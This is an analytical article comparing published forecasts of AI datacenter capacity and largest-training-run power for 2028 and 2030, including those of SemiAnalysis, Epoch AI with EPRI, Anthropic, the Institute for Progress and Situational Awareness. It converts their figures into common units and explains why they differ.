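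The best public evidence of SemiAnalysis's accuracy is in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). Over the previous six months, the firm had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for rented ones. These small changes show that the forecast is stable, but not that it is accurate. The article also says SemiAnalysis correctly predicted 1.7 GW of active power for CoreWeave at the end of 2026, but it compares that prediction with CoreWeave's own guidance for a date that had not yet arrived. Comparing past forecasts with the megawatts actually delivered would be a better test.

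The article was a reply to news reports that half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. Those reports relied on data from Sightline Climate, which expected 12 GW and found only 5 GW under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues answered that satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction for the two largest cloud companies alone. They think Sightline tracked mostly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to slip. Their explanation is plausible, and it shows how much a site count depends on which sites are in the database.

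### Why the count weakens after two or three years

A data center that will open next year already has foundations, a power connection in progress and equipment on order. Most of the critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and several large manufacturers have sold their main products three to four years ahead. The New Jersey building took 10 to 11 months, which SemiAnalysis considers very fast, and the whole process from buying land to delivery can take more than four years. Most of the capacity for the next two years, and some of the third year's, is therefore already visible.

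Large projects can still slip within that period, including one in New Mexico that had money and a customer, which most announced sites lack. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to power the campus with two on-site gas plants. Each plant would have stayed just under the pollution limit at which stricter permits apply, but state regulators found that their emissions could far exceed it. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. The project still needed a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027.

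Many announced sites will never open. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no construction. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was reviewing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, mostly data centers, in a state whose record peak demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW of data center demand there as phantom. It considers a project fairly safe once the project has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits. It leaves out the least likely projects and places other early-stage ones in 2028 or later, so its figures for those years depend on judgments that outsiders can't see.

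A site-by-site count can also undercount, because many of the data centers that will open in 2030 haven't been planned yet. A strict count would therefore shrink in later years, but SemiAnalysis's forecast rises to 84 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say they support the building-by-building forecast with a chip-by-chip forecast of demand and check it against a model of AI companies' finances. The further ahead the forecast runs, the more it resembles Dean's model of chip supply, including the uncertainty about who will pay for the chips.

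The 2030 figure also depends on a rapid expansion of on-site power. SemiAnalysis expects the US grid to gain only about 15 GW of reliable generating capacity a year, rising to about 20 GW by the end of the decade, and other users will need some of it. Data centers would have to generate most of the remaining power themselves. Companies can install fuel cells and small gas engines faster than they can get a grid connection, but nobody has installed 50 GW of them in a year. Dylan Patel said it was hard to predict anything more than four years ahead, and that interest rates, local bans on data centers and limits on the release of new models could slow the buildout.

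### When several sites make one cluster

Forecasting clusters from a list of sites requires an assumption about which sites can train a model together. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, September 2024) describes three Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. The two largest near Council Bluffs had roughly 300 MW and 250 MW, and all four together would reach about 1 GW by 2026. These sites could be counted as a cluster of a few hundred megawatts or of 1 GW. The same question applies to Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which SemiAnalysis describes as a 1 GW training cluster of Meta-owned and leased buildings, with training across campuses.

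Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups have to combine their results after each step before any of them continues. Distance between sites lengthens that wait because signals take longer to arrive. One chip that runs 10% slow delays the entire run by 10%, and a single failure can force 100,000 chips to restart from the last saved version of the model.

SemiAnalysis expected developers to reduce these delays by having distant sites exchange results less often than nearby ones, or by letting each site continue without waiting. Both approaches let the sites' copies of the model diverge, and researchers had not worked out how to merge them for the largest models. The leading models of 2024 were all trained with every chip synchronized at each step, including Gemini 1 Ultra, which Google trained across several data centers. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI and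 Microsoft planned to link very large campuses across the country and train across all of them, and it expected them to be the first to have a system of several gigawatts.

In its 2025 study of decentralized training, Epoch AI supported its 2024 conclusion that distance is a minor obstacle, even with the strict method, by designing a 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be beside an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber network would connect them. At 30% utilization, the system could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. This figure is based on the chips' 8-bit speed, so the 16-bit equivalent is about half as much.

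The design depends on how often the sites must exchange results. For a model with 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Epoch AI estimates that chips could usefully process about 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of text) between updates. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens would then take 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed 5% of that time, about 250 milliseconds, for communication. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data at 6 petabits per second would take about 190 milliseconds more. In the worst case, the run would last 105 days instead of 100.

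| Part of the system | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Data center buildings, power and cooling | $90 billion |
| Servers with chips | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 0.2% to the total cost, so money is not the obstacle, but bandwidth might be. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and in 2024 SemiAnalysis thought 1 petabit per second between regions was a reasonable assumption. At that speed, each exchange would take about 1.2 seconds, and the run could take up to a quarter longer. Both groups expect closing the gap to be affordable, because most of the cost of fiber is digging the trench and extra strands are cheap.

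The calculation leaves out much of the practical difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that developers have already solved coordinating hundreds of thousands of chips inside each site, and it doubts that these particular power plants would provide so much capacity. A network of 23 sites has more points of failure, needs permits in many states, and would not suit a future training method that required more communication. The practical evidence is limited to smaller cases. Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. In 2026 Dylan Patel still cited the difficulty of training across sites as one reason a company with 2 GW might use only 200 MW for a run.

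Decentralization has one large advantage, access to power. US utilities take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 MW, and they hesitate to build for a single customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if those data centers cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can find the power, and to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each when they want more than 10 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI's central forecast for the largest training run of 2030 is 9.5 GW, just under that level.

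## A developer's own statement by Anthropic

Anthropic is the only one of the five forecasters that trains frontier models, so it knows how much power it plans to use. In July 2025 it published *Build AI in America* and a short post summarizing it. In the post, Anthropic projected that it would need a 2 GW data center to develop a single advanced model in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It expected frontier training in the United States to need 20 to 25 GW by 2028, about twice New York City's peak demand, and the whole US AI sector to need at least 50 GW.

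In the full paper, Anthropic adds a condition that is missing from the post. It expects to use data centers of these sizes "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential", and also says the country is not on track to meet AI's power needs by 2028. The 5 GW is therefore the amount Anthropic would want if it could get the power. This makes the forecast hard to test, because Anthropic could still say it was right about the need if the largest run of 2028 drew only 1 GW.

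### The change from 2027 to 2028

Anthropic (2025) had given an earlier date in advice it submitted to the White House on March 6 for the AI Action Plan. It projected that "by 2027" training a single frontier model would require networked computing clusters drawing about 5 GW. EPRI interpreted this as a 5 GW distributed cluster in 2027 and included it in its list of large data centers, commenting that Anthropic had no concrete plan to build it and that a cluster of that size by 2027 would be well ahead of the historical trend. EPRI's list, published in August, still used the 2027 date, which Anthropic had already replaced.

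| Anthropic's statement | One training run | US frontier training | US AI sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 submission | About 5 GW by 2027 | Tens of additional GW within three years | Proposed target of 50 additional GW by 2027 |
| July 2025 paper and post | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | 20–25 GW by 2028 | At least 50 GW by 2028 |
| 2026 post on electricity prices | "Gigawatts", soon | No figure | At least 50 GW over the next several years |

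In four and a half months, the projected date for 5 GW moved from 2027 to 2028, and the figure for 2027 fell from 5 GW to 2 GW. The March projection was about frontier models in general and the July post was about Anthropic's own models, but the summary of the July paper also gives 2028 for frontier models in general. The later date therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic expected a competitor to reach 5 GW first. Neither July document mentions the 2027 date or explains the change.

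The meaning of the 50 GW figure also changed. In March it was a target for new power supply on top of what the AI industry already had. In July it was the total the industry would need, including existing capacity, and the deadline was a year later than the March one.

### Where the totals come from

Anthropic supports the 50 GW figure mainly with other organizations' estimates for 2028. The lowest, a 2023 forecast by the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, was 14 to 19 GW for AI data centers worldwide. SemiAnalysis forecast about 80 GW of critical IT power for AI worldwide, including 56 GW in the United States, and RAND projected 117 GW worldwide. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 74 to 132 GW for all US data centers, and Anthropic assumes that AI will account for most of that. Because the United States uses almost half of the world's data center electricity, Anthropic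 concludes that the country must be ready to run at least 50 GW of AI capacity to keep pace.

The conclusion follows from these sources. At a 45% share, RAND's total implies 53 GW in the United States, and the American part of the SemiAnalysis forecast exceeds 50 GW even without counting cooling. However, the three larger estimates are not fully independent, because they all start from projections of chip production or sales. If chipmakers produce less than expected, or customers can't find power for the chips, all three will be too high. Anthropic also describes them as estimates from 2025, but SemiAnalysis published its forecast in March 2024 and the Berkeley laboratory published its own in December 2024.

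In the post, Anthropic reaches the same total by adding 20 to 25 GW for frontier training to at least as much for inference. This gives a minimum of 40 to 50 GW, and only the upper end of that range supports "at least 50".

The training figure comes from multiplying 5 GW by four or five companies. The paper says "a handful" of American developers will need similar capacity for their most advanced runs, but it doesn't name them. It assumes they will all reach the same scale by the same year. If only two companies trained at 5 GW in 2028 and three others at 2 GW, the total would be 16 GW.

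Anthropic doesn't explain how it arrived at the 5 GW figure or state how many chips the run would use, how long it would last or how much training compute it would need. It says that its internal research and public data show models improving predictably with more compute and energy. This explains why it wants larger runs, but not why they should need 5 GW. It also says that leading developers and outside experts expect a single state-of-the-art model to require a 5 GW data center "by 2028-2030". Anthropic says this range agrees with its own projections, although its own date is at the early end.

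Anthropic cites two publications from October 2024 for the range. One is a note by the law firm DLA Piper that describes what leading AI companies expect, and the other is a report by the Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress estimated that by 2030 the largest training clusters would need about one million AI chips and 5 GW of power. Unlike Anthropic, it explained its method. It started with training compute growing about fivefold a year and asked how much of that growth developers could achieve without larger clusters.

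Much of the earlier growth in training compute had come from longer runs and better use of the chips. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast, because its run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and used 33% of the chips' theoretical speed instead of 20%. The Institute calculated that much less of this kind of gain was left. Perfect utilization, which no one expects to reach, would increase training compute by a factor of 2.5, and extending runs to 14 months would increase it by a factor of 4.4. Together they would cover only about 18 months of growth, after which the clusters themselves would have to grow.

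The size was based largely on companies' plans. The most important was a supercomputer reportedly planned by Microsoft and OpenAI, which would need up to 5 GW and could open as early as 2028. The Institute judged that clusters of this size would be in line with the growth in training compute.

The estimate implies 5 kW per chip, more than twice what a Blackwell chip and its supporting equipment need. That is plausible for 2030, because each new generation of AI chips has been larger and used more power. Epoch AI's projection for the leading supercomputer of June 2030 implies a similar 4.5 kW per chip. The Institute's cluster is a little over half the size of that system, and its 5 GW is near the bottom of the range that Epoch AI and EPRI later gave for 2030. So one of the two sources Anthropic cites for a 5 GW run is in line with the slower forecasts and projects 5 GW two years later than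 Anthropic does.

The Microsoft and OpenAI plan also fits 2030 better than 2028. According to EPRI, the campus would have opened in 2028 and reached 5 GW by 2030, but Microsoft may have since pulled out. OpenAI had separately shown the White House a proposal for 5 GW data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc* reports that the proposal included estimates of the economic benefit for each state, from $16 billion in West Virginia to $20 billion in Texas, and a comparison of American and Chinese construction.

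The outside support Anthropic cites for the 5 GW figure is partly circular, because it comes from a law firm's account of what developers expect and a think tank's estimate that relies on developers' plans. Several companies evidently wanted clusters of this size, but that is weaker evidence than several independent calculations with the same result would be.

### One site or several

In March, Anthropic described the power that "networked computing clusters", which could be far apart, would draw. In July it described a 5 GW data center for a single run. Anthropic adds that companies train the largest models mostly within single data centers and that the country needs to deliver huge amounts of electricity to a few specific places. The 20 to 25 GW would be split across several locations, but that is the total for all companies. The most natural reading of the July paper is that each run would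 use one site.

A "site" of this size could still be a group of neighboring campuses, like Google's in Iowa and Nebraska. According to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, few places in the United States could support even a 1 GW project. The Institute for Progress expected 5 GW clusters to span several data centers, possibly in different regions. Anthropic doesn't discuss this option in the July paper, although its March wording allowed for it.

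Anthropic's proposals for power supply spread the power plants across multiple sites. It thought building 5 GW of generation next to a data center by 2028 would be difficult, since even the largest American nuclear plants reach only about 4 to 4.5 GW, so the data center would need a grid connection to bring in power from elsewhere.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the run would use the whole 5 GW. If the data center also served users or ran experiments during training, the run would draw less. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the figure is critical IT power or facility power. Facility power is more likely, because its proposals are about supplying electricity to whole sites. In that case, the critical IT power would be about 3.8 to 4.5 GW.

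### How much weight a developer's forecast deserves

Anthropic knows things that outside analysts have to guess, such as the size of its next planned run, its contracts for chips and data centers, and how much its models have improved with scale. For 2027, there is also some public evidence of a matching plan. Amazon is building a campus for Anthropic in Indiana, which EPRI lists with a first phase of 450 MW and 400,000 Amazon Trainium 2 chips in 2025, growing to 2.2 GW at an unspecified date. A 2 GW run in 2027 would fit there if Amazon finished the campus in time. The run would need about as much power as Anthropic's whole fleet at the beginning of 2026, as estimated by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. EPRI lists no comparable site for Anthropic's 5 GW run.

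The construction schedule in the July paper leaves little room for a 5 GW run in 2028. Anthropic expects a gigawatt-scale data center to take 18 to 24 months to build, so developers would need their permits by 2026. An appendix gives target dates for projects on federal land:

| Project | Target for completion |
|---|---|
| Solar plants and batteries | January 2028 |
| Data centers for frontier training | Early 2028 |
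| Transmission lines | Early 2028 |
| Natural gas plants | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | Late 2028 |

Anthropic says these targets are not forecasts. They assume that the government adopts the paper's proposals successfully and that shortages of equipment or money cause no serious delays. The targets for gas plants also leave out the time it takes to get turbines. Even so, the gas and geothermal plants would be ready nearly a year after the data centers. A training run that began in early 2028 would depend on solar power, batteries and the grid, and utilities typically take four to six years to connect new power plants. Anthropic hoped to cut that to two or three years.

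Anthropic also uses the paper to argue for faster permits. It asks the government to lease federal land for data centers, shorten environmental reviews and approve some power lines without the states. As a last resort, it suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make utilities connect AI data centers. A forecast that each leading developer will soon need as much power as several nuclear reactors produce makes such measures easier to justify. Like OpenAI in its proposal, Anthropic makes a comparison with China, which it says added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States.

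The date also matters to the argument. A 2028 deadline is close enough to be urgent but late enough for permits granted in 2026 to help. The 5 GW cluster that Anthropic projected in March for 2027 would have required construction to start almost at once. The later date given in July suits the policy argument better but is also more realistic, and the two documents don't show which consideration led to the change. The revision did lower the figure for 2027, which Anthropic would have had little reason to do if it only wanted the largest possible number.

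The Institute for Progress also has a policy agenda. Its *Special Compute Zones*, a later report in the same series, uses the 5 GW training cluster as part of its case for government action. Arnab Datta, who co-wrote the 2024 estimate, later presented a plan for getting such clusters built in the United States within three to five years. In *Compute in America*, he proposed faster environmental reviews, federal loans and priority for data centers' turbine orders. But the Institute published its growth rate and its assumptions about run length and utilization, so readers who expect compute to grow fourfold a year instead of fivefold can redo the estimate, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Anthropic's 5 GW figure.

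Anthropic's 2 GW figure for 2027 deserves more weight than its 5 GW figure for 2028, because 2027 was closer and a campus of about the right size was already under construction. The 5 GW figure is better treated as an upper estimate, since it depends on power that Anthropic did not expect the country to supply without a change in policy.

### The wording in 2026

In a 2026 post about electricity prices, Anthropic wrote that training a single frontier model "will soon require gigawatts of power" and that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years". The post is compatible with the July 2025 forecast but does not mention 5 GW or 2028.

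The change in wording is weak evidence that Anthropic has reduced its plans, because the post was meant to reassure people about their electricity bills, which gave the company little reason to advertise a 5 GW data center. In the post, Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers, pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, help bring new power plants online, and reduce its power use when demand on the grid is highest. Anthropic does not appear to have published a new dated forecast for a single training run, so the July 2025 figures are still the most specific ones available from the company.

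## The forecasts in common units and the causes of the gaps

Forecasts for the largest training system of 2030 range from 4 GW to 100 GW, a factor of 25, but the training compute behind them mostly falls between 2e29 and 5e29 FLOP. The forecasts therefore differ less in the compute of the largest run than in its power draw, its duration and the month of the year they describe.

### Conversion rules

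Few of the forecasts include all four of H100e, FLOP, gigawatts and dollars, so the tables below use three conversions to calculate missing figures. These are in italics, and a dash marks a quantity the forecaster left out.

For training compute, the tables assume a run of 100 days at 35% utilization:

**1 million H100e × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds = 3.0e27 FLOP**

Anthropic gave no chip count, so the tables convert its gigawatts at 550 W per H100e, Dean's figure for Nvidia's Rubin chips. The conversions for Epoch AI and EPRI start from 1,500 W per H100 at the beginning of 2025 and apply efficiency gains of 33% a year, which gives 640 W per H100e at the start of 2028 and 360 W at the start of 2030. They do not use EPRI's faster rate of 52% because it includes a switch to 8-bit training, which yields more FLOP from the same chips but adds no H100e.

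The tables use a cost of $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. The lower figure comes from *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by Dean and Dwarkesh Patel, which equates $2 trillion of spending in 2030 with about 66 GW. The higher figure comes from the forum estimate for a 5 GW system. EPRI expects the cost per gigawatt to stay roughly constant because chips' computation per dollar improves about as fast as their computation per watt.

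### The forecasts for 2028

| Forecast | Date | H100e | Training compute (FLOP) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, largest cluster | About August 2028 | 10M | *3.0e28* | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| Anthropic, one training run | 2028 | *9.1M* | *2.7e28* | 5 GW | *$150–200 billion* |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, largest run | Start of 2028 | *1.6–3.1M* | *3.0e28* | 1–2 GW | *$30–80 billion* |
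| Epoch AI, leading supercomputer | June 2028 | 3M | *9e27* | 2 GW | $50 billion for hardware |
| Dean, chips on the largest run | December 2027 | *2.9M* | 4e28 | *1.6 GW* | *$48–64 billion* |
| Dean, leader's whole fleet | December 2027 | 15–20M | – | 10 GW | *$300–400 billion* |
| SemiAnalysis | – | – | – | – | – |

SemiAnalysis forecasts capacity for 2028 but no training run, so its row is empty. The FLOP figure for Epoch AI and EPRI is Grok 3's 4e26 FLOP multiplied by 4.2 for each of three years.

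Four of the forecasts put the largest training run in about 2028 at 3e28 to 4e28 FLOP, although their power figures range from 1 to 10 GW. Anthropic's 5 GW would power almost as many H100e as the 10 GW in Situational Awareness, because Situational Awareness assumes that power per H100e stays at 1 kW.

The forecasts agree less closely than they appear to in the column. Dean's 4e28 FLOP is the total for 21 months of training, from April 2026 to December 2027, so fewer than 3 million H100e can reach it. The 3e28 FLOP in the Epoch AI and EPRI row would need more power than the same row shows. Their central estimate of 1.4 GW would power about 2.2 million H100e. Over the 150 days they expect a run to last by then, those chips would perform 1.0e28 FLOP, or at most 2e28 at 8 bits. The 3e28 forecast starts from Grok 3, while the power forecast starts from a trend line well below Grok 3.

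### The forecasts for 2030

| Forecast | Date | H100e | Training compute (FLOP) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, largest cluster | About August 2030 | 100M | *3.0e29* | 100 GW | $1 trillion or more |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, largest run | Start of 2030 | *11–44M* | *5.2e29* | 4–16 GW | *$120–640 billion* |
| Epoch AI, 2024 feasibility study | 2030 | 20M | 2e29 | 6 GW | Hundreds of billions |
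| Epoch AI, leading supercomputer | June 2030 | 20M | *6e28* | 9 GW | $200 billion for hardware |
| Dean | – | – | – | – | – |
| Dean's model, extended by this reference | December 2030 | *19–50M* | *0.6–1.5e29* | *6–17 GW* | *$180–680 billion* |
| Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis | – | – | – | – | – |

The empty rows belong to forecasts that end before 2030 or, for SemiAnalysis, cover no single run.

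Aschenbrenner's cluster would perform 3.0e29 FLOP in 100 days. Extrapolating from Grok 3's total at Epoch AI's growth rate gives 5.2e29 FLOP by the start of 2030. The interval around that growth rate, 3.6 to 4.9 times a year, gives a range of 2.4e29 to 1.1e30 FLOP, which includes Aschenbrenner's figure. Two entries, for the supercomputer and Dean's extended model, are low mainly because of the 100-day rule.

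The dollar and chip figures in Situational Awareness also agree more closely with each other than with its power figure. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys 33 GW, which would run 93 million H100e at 360 W each. That is close to Aschenbrenner's 100 million.

### Fifty gigawatts on three dates

Dean expects the whole American AI sector to have about 50 GW of capacity at the end of 2027. Anthropic says the country will need at least that much for AI by 2028, and EPRI says the sector's capacity could exceed 50 GW by 2030.

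These forecasts imply very different growth rates. EPRI assumes the United States had 5 GW in 2025. If it had that much at the start of the year, capacity would have to multiply by 2.2 each year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2027, by 1.8 to reach it by the end of 2028, and by 1.6 to reach it by the start of 2030.

The forecasters also expect the largest run to use different shares of the same 50 GW. It would use 1.6 GW (3%) in Dean's forecast, 5 GW (10%) in Anthropic's and 9.5 GW (19%) in the central estimate of Epoch AI and EPRI. The shares rise partly because each forecast is for a later date than the one before, and all three expect runs to keep growing faster than the industry for some time.

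### Power per H100e

The 2030 figures depend more on the assumed power per H100e than on any other assumption. Aschenbrenner held it at 1 kW. If it was 1 kW in 2024 and efficiency improves by 33% a year, a cluster of 100 million H100e would need 18 GW in 2030. At 52% a year, it would need 8 GW.

| Power per H100e in 2030 | Basis | A cluster of 100M H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W | Situational Awareness | 100 GW |
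| 450 W | Epoch AI's supercomputer projection, June 2030 | *45 GW* |
| *360 W* | 1,500 W at the start of 2025, improving 33% a year | *36 GW* |
| *275 W* | Dean's 550 W in 2027, improving 26% a year | *28 GW* |
| *181 W* | 1,000 W in 2024, improving 33% a year | *18 GW* |
| *81 W* | 1,000 W in 2024, improving 52% a year | *8 GW* |

The last two rows are too low because they assume an H100 with its supporting equipment needed 1,000 W in 2024, when it needed 1,400 to 1,500 W. The final row also wrongly treats 8-bit training as a gain in chip efficiency. A range of roughly 28 to 45 GW fits the evidence on chips better and is still less than half the published figure.

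Two measurements of existing data centers give an independent check on the rate of efficiency gain. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year.

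Efficiency growth of 43% a year is faster than the 33% in the tables, and none of it comes from lower precision. But the figure covers only about two years, during which the largest sites moved from the H100 to much better chips, so it may include a jump that won't recur every year. If 43% held until 2030, the power needed per H100e would fall from 1,500 W in 2025 to about 250 W, and Aschenbrenner's cluster would need 25 GW.

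### Run length

The central estimate of 9.5 GW assumes that the largest run of 2030 will last about 200 days. The power needed for the same training compute would change a great deal with a different run length.

| Length of the run in 2030 | Power for the same training compute |
|---|---|
| 60 days | *32 GW* |
| 100 days | *19 GW* |
| 200 days (Epoch AI and EPRI) | 9.5 GW |
| 270 days | *7 GW* |

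Evidence supports both ends of this table. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On that trend, developers would reach nine months around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). But Epoch AI's later evidence suggests that recent frontier runs have settled at about two months, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gives the same length for Anthropic's Mythos.

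Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The 32 GW in the first row is based on the assumption that developers make up for shorter runs with larger clusters. A developer that can't get enough power would more likely train a smaller model, in which case the power forecast would be right but the compute forecast would be too high.

Run length also explains why 20 million H100e appear twice in the 2030 table with such different amounts of compute. At 35% utilization, they perform 6e28 FLOP in 100 days, 1.8e29 in the 300 days of the 2024 feasibility study, and 2.9e29 in the 16 months that the supercomputer projection implies. The last figure is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's.

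### One run or a whole fleet

Dean's 10 GW for December 2027 covers everything the leading company does with its chips, so it isn't comparable with Aschenbrenner's 10 GW for 2028 or with the 1 to 2 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI expect at almost the same date. In Dean's scenario, the company uses 2.9 million H100e for training at that point, which would draw 1.6 GW. His forecast for single runs agrees with those of Epoch AI and EPRI.

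The fleet is six times the size of the run partly because Dean's fictional company has turned to automated research by then. If the company kept 40% of its fleet on training, as in 2025, the run would draw 4 GW, close to Anthropic's forecast of 5 GW for a year later. A company would match Aschenbrenner's forecast if it devoted its whole fleet to one run, but no forecaster expects that, and leading companies in 2026 use far less than half of their fleets for a single run.

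A model count that EPRI cites suggests that training all the models of 2030 will take about five times as much compute as the largest run. Five runs of 9.5 GW and 200 days each would use as much energy as 26 GW running all year, or about a quarter of the 100 GW that EPRI projects for AI worldwide. A single 100 GW cluster would take up EPRI's entire projected total, so Aschenbrenner's forecast for one cluster depends on his much larger forecast for the industry.

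### Starting points and dates

Epoch AI and EPRI start their forecast at 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, but Grok 3 drew 150 MW. Whether Anthropic's forecast of 5 GW in 2028 breaks with the trend or extends it depends on both the starting point and the month.

| Power at the start of 2025 | Yearly growth needed for 5 GW by the start of 2028 | Yearly growth needed for 5 GW by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
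| 80 MW (fitted trend) | *4.0x* | *2.8x* |
| 150 MW (Grok 3) | *3.2x* | *2.4x* |

Epoch AI and EPRI expect growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Both figures in the last column fall within that range, unlike those for the start of the year. Anthropic gave no month, but if it meant late 2028, its forecast is compatible with the study that treated its earlier statement as far ahead of the trend.

Aschenbrenner's dates need a similar correction. In the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he counts forward from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, so his rows describe August of each year. The published range of Epoch AI and EPRI fits the start of 2030, more than seven months earlier. If Aschenbrenner's cluster grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it would have only about 50 million H100e at the start of 2030 and would perform 1.5e29 FLOP in 100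 days. Matching the dates therefore brings the forecasts closer in power but moves them apart in compute, since Epoch AI's trend gives 5.2e29 FLOP.

### From 100 GW to 9.5 GW

Three of these corrections are enough to turn Aschenbrenner's forecast into Epoch AI and EPRI's central forecast. All the calculations below are this reference's own.

| Step | Change | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
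| Situational Awareness as published | – | – | 100 GW |
| Date | August 2030 to January 2030 | *2.0* | *50 GW* |
| Power per H100e | 1,000 W to 360 W | *2.8* | *18 GW* |
| Starting point | Grok 3's 150 MW to the trend line's 80 MW | *1.9* | *9.5 GW* |

Nothing in the table affects how fast clusters grow. Aschenbrenner expects the H100e in the largest cluster to grow 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI and EPRI expect power to grow 2.6 times a year and efficiency 1.33 times, so the H100e grow 3.5 times. Epoch AI measured growth of only 2.5 times a year in the speed of the leading AI supercomputers. The growth rate in its forecast with EPRI is higher, and close to Aschenbrenner's, because the forecast assumes that run lengths will grow more slowly than before.

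The match is partly luck, because xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, the same year Aschenbrenner had placed one. If the largest cluster of 2024 had been half as big, the same calculation would have left a twofold gap. The second step also depends on the 33% annual rate. At 52% a year, the result would be 9 GW before any correction for the starting point.

### Lead times

Both calculations assume that the largest cluster will grow more than threefold a year until 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the growth of AI companies' computing resources will slow before then. Because the returns on a much larger system are uncertain, investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase at a time rather than a thousandfold increase at once, and will wait until the company has deployed the resulting model before deciding on the next increase.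 Each wait is longer than the last because larger projects take longer to build.

| Investment by one company | What takes the time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
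| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion of computing hardware in 2025, and its compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar system around 2030. Longer lead times would push that date to about 2035.

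The article is uncertain about the size of the delay. It puts the increase at around a year per tenfold step near the beginning, but at eight months near the end, where it also calls four months plausible. The argument concerns a company's total stock of chips, and Epoch AI says a developer could raise the training compute of its largest run fivefold a year for another year or two by giving that run a larger share of the stock. So the delay applies directly to Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, but only loosely to a run of 4 to 16 GW.

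Companies have since spent faster than the article assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This does not refute the argument, because most of that money pays for data centers ordered a year or more earlier, and Anthropic started from a low base.

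The evidence on construction is also better than the table suggests. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* also estimates two years. A company that wants a new site for a run at the start of 2030 therefore has to commit to it by about the start of 2028.

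Committing in time requires a good forecast of demand. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel calculate that if the large cloud companies plan for spending to grow 30% a year and later want 40%, they will be about 20 GW short in 2030.

### Power supply

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes the strongest case that manufacturers can supply enough gas turbines. The three largest makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Electric, expect to sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, enough for around 100 GW of generating capacity. Together they invest about $5 billion a year, so if the cloud companies offered $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of that investment.

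Buyers could afford this because power generation makes up only about 7% of a data center's cost, and doubling that expense is cheaper than leaving chips idle. Chips account for 60 to 70% of the investment and lose their value in about three years, so each month they sit without electricity wastes a lot of money.

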